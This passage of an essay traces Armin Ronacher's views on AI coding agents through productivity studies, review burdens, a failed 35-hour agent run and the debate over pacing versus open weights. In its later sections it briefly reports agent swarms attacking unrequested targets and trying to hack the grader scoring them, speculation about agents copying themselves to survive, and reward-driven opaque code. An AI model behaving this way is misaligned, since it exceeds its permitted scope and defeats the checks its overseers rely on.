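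Glyph was worn out by the subject of AI, which he could neither settle nor avoid. Ronacher's advice was to "just assume AI will win out", so that it matters less which product leads this month. Ronacher found this calming. It is sensible advice about attention, because a programmer who expects agents to become normal can ignore most product launches. But Glyph was tired largely because he could not tell whether the claims about AI were true or the harms acceptable. To follow the advice, he would have to assume an answer to the first question and ignore the second. A technology can also succeed without being good, as critics of social media would point out.

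Other readers later disliked the same attitude. In December 2025, Ronacher asked on the social network Mastodon whether its users were still "massively against AI". *Is this platform still massively against AI or has it moved more towards acceptance?* (2025), a programmer's blog post named after his question, objected to "the tone of inevitability". Ronacher had separated specific concerns, which people can work on, from "abstract fears". The blogger listed polluted information, lost privacy and code nobody knows how to fix, and said that these were already hurting people. A commenter asked what the alternative to acceptance was, since one person's refusal would not make the technology go away. That is a fair question about individuals, but companies and governments have more options.

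### Measured speed and felt speed

Glyph had observed that "Little scientific data exists" to settle the conflict between his experience and the enthusiasts'. A month later METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, published some. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and for nearly every task a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. They defined the tasks before the flip, so using AI would not look more productive just because it led to longer code or split work into more pieces. The developers reported their own times, and METR used screen recordings to check how they worked. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude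 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they could choose not to use AI.

The developers forecast that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%. AI increased it by 19%, but afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. On a task that takes an hour by hand, those averages mean a developer expects to need about 46 minutes with AI, takes 71, and believes it took 48. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

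The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the study had so few developers, and METR's interval runs from 2% to 39%. The recordings and surveys suggest some causes. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why developers thought it made them faster, though METR found no clear evidence that they were giving up speed to save effort.

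Ronacher's 30% was a gain in free time, so the trial, which measured speed, does not refute it. But the figure is also his own impression, and METR's developers misjudged how AI affected their working time by about 39 percentage points, more than the whole gain he reported. His circumstances were more favorable than theirs, since he was starting from nothing and their projects averaged over a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large gains on small new projects. The slowdown is better evidence about the kind of established open-source code that Glyph was reluctant to expose to AI.

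The tools in the trial were also becoming outdated before METR published its results. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant who works on the LessWrong website's code could not remember using agents at all at the start and wrote that models had become strikingly more capable since February. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who had returned from the first study and by 4% for the 47 new ones. The intervals ranged from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the new ones, so both include the possibility of no effect.

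METR regards these figures as unreliable and probably too low. Many developers would not join a study that made them do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken. The experiment largely failed to measure speed, but it provides some evidence against Glyph's theory about mandates, because these developers worked on their own open-source projects and many turned down paid work to avoid giving up AI for half of it.

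Later estimates are higher but rest on weaker methods. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. People use AI to make things they would not otherwise have made, which raises speed more than value. METR's own staff, who knew about the gap between perceived and measured speed in the 2025 study, gave the lowest estimates of any group. In July, METR's Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, based on the amount of code the company was merging, though some colleagues disagreed. By then it was no longer reasonable to use the 19% slowdown to describe current agents.

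*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who took up AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Those who went from autocomplete to agents, including agents that work unattended, recorded 180% more sets of code changes but only 30% more releases of finished software. The paper attributes the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes. These results fit Ronacher's "not really" better than the talk of rocket fuel. A machine had taken over most of his typing, but his project still moved about as fast as he could decide what to ask for and check what came back.

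## How Ronacher's view developed after the essay

In "90%", a post of 29 September 2025, almost four months after the essay, Ronacher estimated that AI had written more than 90% of the code in one infrastructure component. This strengthens the essay's claim about delegation, because faults in such a component spread to the software that depends on it. But Ronacher also warned of systems that only appear to behave correctly. For example, a service might pass every test with one user but lose data when two requests arrive together. The 90% is a share of the code written, so it doesn't measure how long Ronacher spent deciding what to ask for and checking the result.

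### The cost of review

Ronacher looked back at the June essay in *A Year Of Vibes* (Ronacher, 2025), dated 22 December, and quoted its line about working "almost entirely hands-off". He was still "blown away" by LLMs with tool use, and agents now helped him organize his life as well as write code. Yet he had not managed "to give in to the machine". He treated the work as regular software engineering and reviewed a lot. He had seen people do well after giving up that way of working, and did not know what to make of it.

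Ronacher also acknowledged that he had "nothing beyond vibes" to support his preference for Claude over Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. He had often reported failing with MCP, a standard for connecting LLMs to other software, while others found it very useful. The 30% figure in the June essay was also based on a feeling.

Ronacher also became uneasy about the tools themselves. He found it increasingly hard not to form "parasocial bonds" with some of them, the kind of one-sided attachment people have to celebrities. For two years he had tried to think of models as "mere token tumblers", but this no longer worked for him. He thought it would be a mistake to treat them as human, and he disliked the word "agent" because he thought agency and responsibility should stay with people. In the June essay he had called for responsibility without explaining what it required, and this view begins to explain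 it.

Ronacher thought responsible programmers should not submit unreviewed code and leave somebody else to sort it out. He found such contributions to open-source projects "rage-inducing", and his contribution guidelines had not stopped them. He wanted reviewers to be able to see the prompts and failed attempts behind a change.

*Agent Psychosis*, from January 2026, explains why the problem is hard to contain. In a passage quoted by the blogger Jim Nielsen, Ronacher says that producing a change takes a minute of prompting and a few minutes of waiting, while an honest review takes many times longer. Suppose a change takes five minutes to produce and thirty to review. In an hour, one person can then create six hours of work for a maintainer, who cannot skip the bad changes because they look the same as good ones at first. Ronacher gained time in June 2025 on a project where he reviewed his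 own agent's work, but when someone else does the review, the time one person gains can come out of the reviewer's.

By May 2026, Ronacher was receiving machine-written bug reports about Pi, an open-source coding agent he works on. Willison quoted his complaint that the reports' conclusions were often inaccurate "but always full of confidence". Ronacher asked people to report only what they had observed: the command they ran, what they expected, what happened and the exact error.

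Pi is also part of Ronacher's commercial interest in AI. A speaker profile, AI Engineer's *Armin Ronacher*, describes Earendil, the company he co-founded, as developing "open, human-directed AI software". Pi, which fits that description, competes with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, but programmers can also run it with those companies' models. Ronacher therefore has a stake both in agents being useful and in the two companies not controlling how people use them. In December he had warned readers that many people with opinions about AI tools online have a financial interest in one of them.

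Two posts from July 2026 qualify the essay's picture of steady progress. In *24 posts tagged “armin-ronacher”*, Willison quotes Ronacher's finding that two newer Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes added invented fields when they called Pi's editing tool, which older Claude models did not do. The edits themselves were usually correct, but Pi had to reject the call and ask again.

The other post, *The Tower Keeps Rising* (Ronacher, 2026), concerns teams. Ronacher did not doubt that an agent makes an individual developer far more capable of changing a program. But he argued that a large project also depends on its members sharing an understanding of how the program works and why. Someone who wanted to change a colleague's storage code used to have to read it and ask questions, and this friction maintained that understanding. Glyph had made a similar argument about tedious code in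 2025, which Ronacher did not answer at the time, but a year later he had found his own example of a useful nuisance.

### Anxiety and anger

In June 2025, Ronacher was puzzled that so many technologists resisted AI. He wrote about them again a year later in *Communities of Not*, which he summarized as being about "the strange hostility that grows in communities built around abstinence" (Ronacher, 2026). He did not place himself in the opposite camp. In *AI and Irontown* (Ronacher, 2026), he later described a film character whom both sides distrust for engaging with them, and linked the remark to his April 2026 post, *The Center Has a Bias*.

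*Anger, Anxiety and Agency* (Ronacher, 2026), dated 24 August, is more sympathetic to people who dislike what is happening. Ronacher was responding to a popular comment on Lobsters, a programmers' forum, that asked how anyone could work in technology and not be angry. He thought anxiety was reasonable, because nobody knows what will become of the profession or whether skills that took years to acquire will still matter. But he thought people who are angry need someone to blame and can easily choose the wrong person. Managers who sound certain about AI may be just as unsure in private, and some worry that a growing share of their costs goes to the AI labs. He urged angry readers to stay curious, experiment, and then "earn the right to decide when resistance is warranted".

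Ronacher was still curious about AI, as he had been in the June essay, but he was no longer confident about jobs. He no longer knew what being a programmer would mean, and on some days he felt "the ground is crumbling beneath me". He also feared that the industry was ignoring AI's effects on society and the climate. Fourteen months earlier, he had told Glyph that the climate problem was about the same with or without AI.

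Ronacher's case against anger is weaker than his case for anxiety. He acknowledged that he was writing as a company owner, and that owning a company gives a person agency, though not foresight. An employee facing the same uncertainty has much less room to act. If a manager dismisses a programmer because of a guess about AI, the manager's private doubts do not make the dismissal any fairer. It is also not obvious that people must experiment with a technology before they may object to losing work because of it.

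### Thirty-five hours with GPT-6 Astra

Two weeks later, Ronacher published *Astra for Coding* (Ronacher, 2026), his most detailed account of an agent failing. It describes a weekend with GPT-6 Astra, a newly released OpenAI model. People had been telling Ronacher to run a "software factory", in which agents build software without supervision. He asked Astra for a version of Python with virtual threads and lexical scoping. Virtual threads let a program do many things at once with fewer computing resources than ordinary threads need. Lexical scoping can confine a variable to the part of the code where it is created, such as a loop. Astra could organize the work in any way, keep notes in a folder and hand parts of the job to other agents.

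Ronacher stopped the run after about 35 hours. It had added 75,000 lines of code in 79 commits (saved sets of changes) and delivered "absolutely nothing of value". He first says it used around 4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that LLMs read and write, and later says around 1 billion. The lower figure accompanies his cost estimate of about $1,200 at OpenAI's prices for developers.

The notes show that the work lost direction. Task names began as 1, 2 and 3 and ended up as labels such as "8b2c2b3". One function in the code selected among more than seventy operations by number alone. Astra had written it for testing, but other parts of the program began to depend on it shortly before Ronacher ended the run. Elsewhere, the code kept functions in a list and called them by position, so number 6 registered one kind of task and number 8 another. A person reading such code has to look up every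 number to find out what it does, and reordering the list would break the code.

Ronacher suspected that training was the cause. Developers can train a model by scoring its attempts at long tasks and making high-scoring behavior more likely. If the score rewards finishing and using few tokens, and barely penalizes bad code, training will favor short code that passes the checks, whether or not a person can follow it. Astra wrote its throwaway commands in an extremely compressed style, which does little harm when nobody keeps them. The same style then appeared in the tests it saved to the project. Two of these tests used 10% fewer tokens than the same tests formatted with a standard tool.

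The 10% is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it, because Ronacher could not see how OpenAI scored the model. The run is also a harsh test, since redesigning a programming language is a huge task, and Ronacher called it "stupid" to prompt a model this way. But he had seen the same habits when using Astra for regular programming. Earlier experiments of this kind had typically ended sooner and produced software that was imperfect but "still digestible".

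The experiment limits what can be concluded from the June essay. Astra could work for a day and a half without Ronacher, but he would still have had to review what it wrote. At 500 lines an hour, reading 75,000 lines would take 150 hours, more than four times as long as the run. The experiment led Ronacher to trust the model less and review its ordinary work more closely.

He still called Astra "absolutely impressive". He found it excellent at operating a computer, and it had helped him work out how his robot vacuum worked. But he thought models had already reached "a pretty good spot" for software engineering, and he complained that Astra and Anthropic's Fable cost much more without giving him correspondingly better results. He compared AI engineering to *neijuan*, a Chinese term for competition that demands ever more effort without improving the output. He suspected that the newest models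 were increasingly for other people, such as lawyers, 3D artists and mathematicians.

### Pacing and open weights

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He still expected AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but wanted companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) summarizes the two developments that changed his mind. AI systems had begun helping to build their successors, at Anthropic and elsewhere, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader scoring them. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could set up a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers that is hard to shut down. He committed Anthropic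 to admitting outside evaluators and asked governments to require the same of its competitors.

Ronacher replied the same day in *P(doom)* (Ronacher, 2026). The title is shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. One Anthropic employee's estimate of more than 10% had spread widely that week. The employee was probably the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, whose estimate Harford (2026) quotes in *The problem with P(doom)* while mocking the habit of making up a number for something so complicated. Ronacher offered no number. He did not expect extinction even if nobody slowed down, though he gave little argument beyond his own impression. But he thought AI improving AI had a good chance of doing "massive damage everywhere".

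Ronacher's doubt about control, which the June 2025 essay had passed over, had also come back. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic were working at such a scale that they could be "completely blind to what their systems are doing". He did not think agents were close to copying themselves onto other machines to survive, but considered it entirely possible. By September 2026 he was complaining that OpenAI's agents were committing "actual crimes" while people shrugged.

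But he worried most about "what this does to us as humans". He says little about this in the post beyond the rising cost of keeping up with everyone else who pays for AI, but two days later, in *Interpreting Pangram*, Ronacher (2026) gave an example of his own. He rewrote every sentence of an LLM-written text by hand, and Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, still rated the result 100% AI. He had also noticed that he was relying more on LLMs to edit his blog and that they had become "much more aggressive editors", which gave him pause.

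Ronacher agreed with Amodei's observations and most of his concerns, but strongly opposed the proposal. He thought that only Anthropic and OpenAI currently mattered at the frontier, and that METR, the proposed evaluator, had close ties to both. The two companies had trained their models on material the public had produced over decades, and he objected that a few American corporations would now decide who could use those models. In the June essay, he had instead expected many competing suppliers. He still wanted that outcome but no longer assumed it would happen by itself.

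Ronacher's remedy was to require open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. He argued that a powerful technology available to everyone "comes with built-in pacing". He thought large labs could run reckless experiments because they distorted the market, for instance by selling subscriptions at a heavy loss. He was grateful to Chinese labs for training open models on the outputs of American models, since Europeans would otherwise depend on two foreign companies.

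*An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026), published the same day, turned a similar idea into a definite rule that a company offering a model to the public must publish its weights. This could plausibly slow the labs, because a company has less reason to spend billions on a model that competitors can run immediately. But the rule exempts models kept for internal use, so a lab could still use an unreleased model to build the next one, which is the first of the two things that alarmed Amodei.

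The most serious objection to open weights is that once people have copied the files, the developer cannot withdraw a dangerous model or make its users install a safer version. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that keeping control of a model depends partly on its developers being willing, or required, to withhold it at signs of trouble. Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed some of its own training, which a company can do only with a model it still controls. Ronacher had taken comfort in people's ability to turn off today's troublesome systems once they found them. That is much harder when copies are running on strangers' computers. Clark describes in *Import AI 467* a prototype virus that uses open-weight models and the hardware of the machines it infects.

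Ronacher answered that the models causing trouble in September 2026 were all closed and American. That is a fair point against treating closed models as the safe option, but weaker evidence that open ones would be safe, because the closed models were also the most capable, and open models may cause similar trouble when they catch up. Ronacher also compared wide availability to mutually assured destruction, in which neither side launches a nuclear attack because the other would retaliate. Retaliation deters attackers only if the victim can identify them, which is often difficult online.

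The stronger argument for open weights is about power. If two companies control a technology that everyone needs, they can set its price and decide who gets it. Ronacher's business would benefit from more choice among models, but so would a university or a small European company.

### Who pays

In *AI and Irontown*, dated 9 November 2026, Ronacher used Hayao Miyazaki's film *Princess Mononoke* to describe the conflict. Irontown gives work and dignity to people whom society has rejected, including former sex workers and people with leprosy, but its mine and weapons factory destroy the surrounding forest. Ronacher saw the same mixture of benefit and harm in AI, which lets people who "were never let in before" build things they previously couldn't. He used it every day, found it empowering and called it "genuine progress for humanity", but added that many of its burdens would fall on people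 who would not benefit.

That admission undercuts the essay's claim that optimism was the more reasonable stance "for everyone". A person who expects to give something up for AI and get little from it has no obvious reason to be optimistic. Ronacher still believed that AI is here to stay, but argued that people had choices about what to build with it and "what we’re willing to sacrifice". That "we" is a problem, because the forest's inhabitants in the film never agreed to the mine. Ronacher hoped for a truce between people who disagree about AI, but did not propose a way to compensate those who lose.

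*Bob's Company* (Ronacher, 2026), a short story of 28 November, portrays those who lose out as employees of Bob, who owns a small software firm. Bob becomes obsessed with coding agents and fires 13 of his 16 engineers. On weekends he dictates requests to his agent and feels, for the first time in about twenty years, that he is building something again. The three remaining engineers have to review the results on Monday. The same tools make it easier for competitors to copy his products, so he may end up with a better company or none. Ronacher did not know how many people like Bob there were, but would be surprised if there were none.
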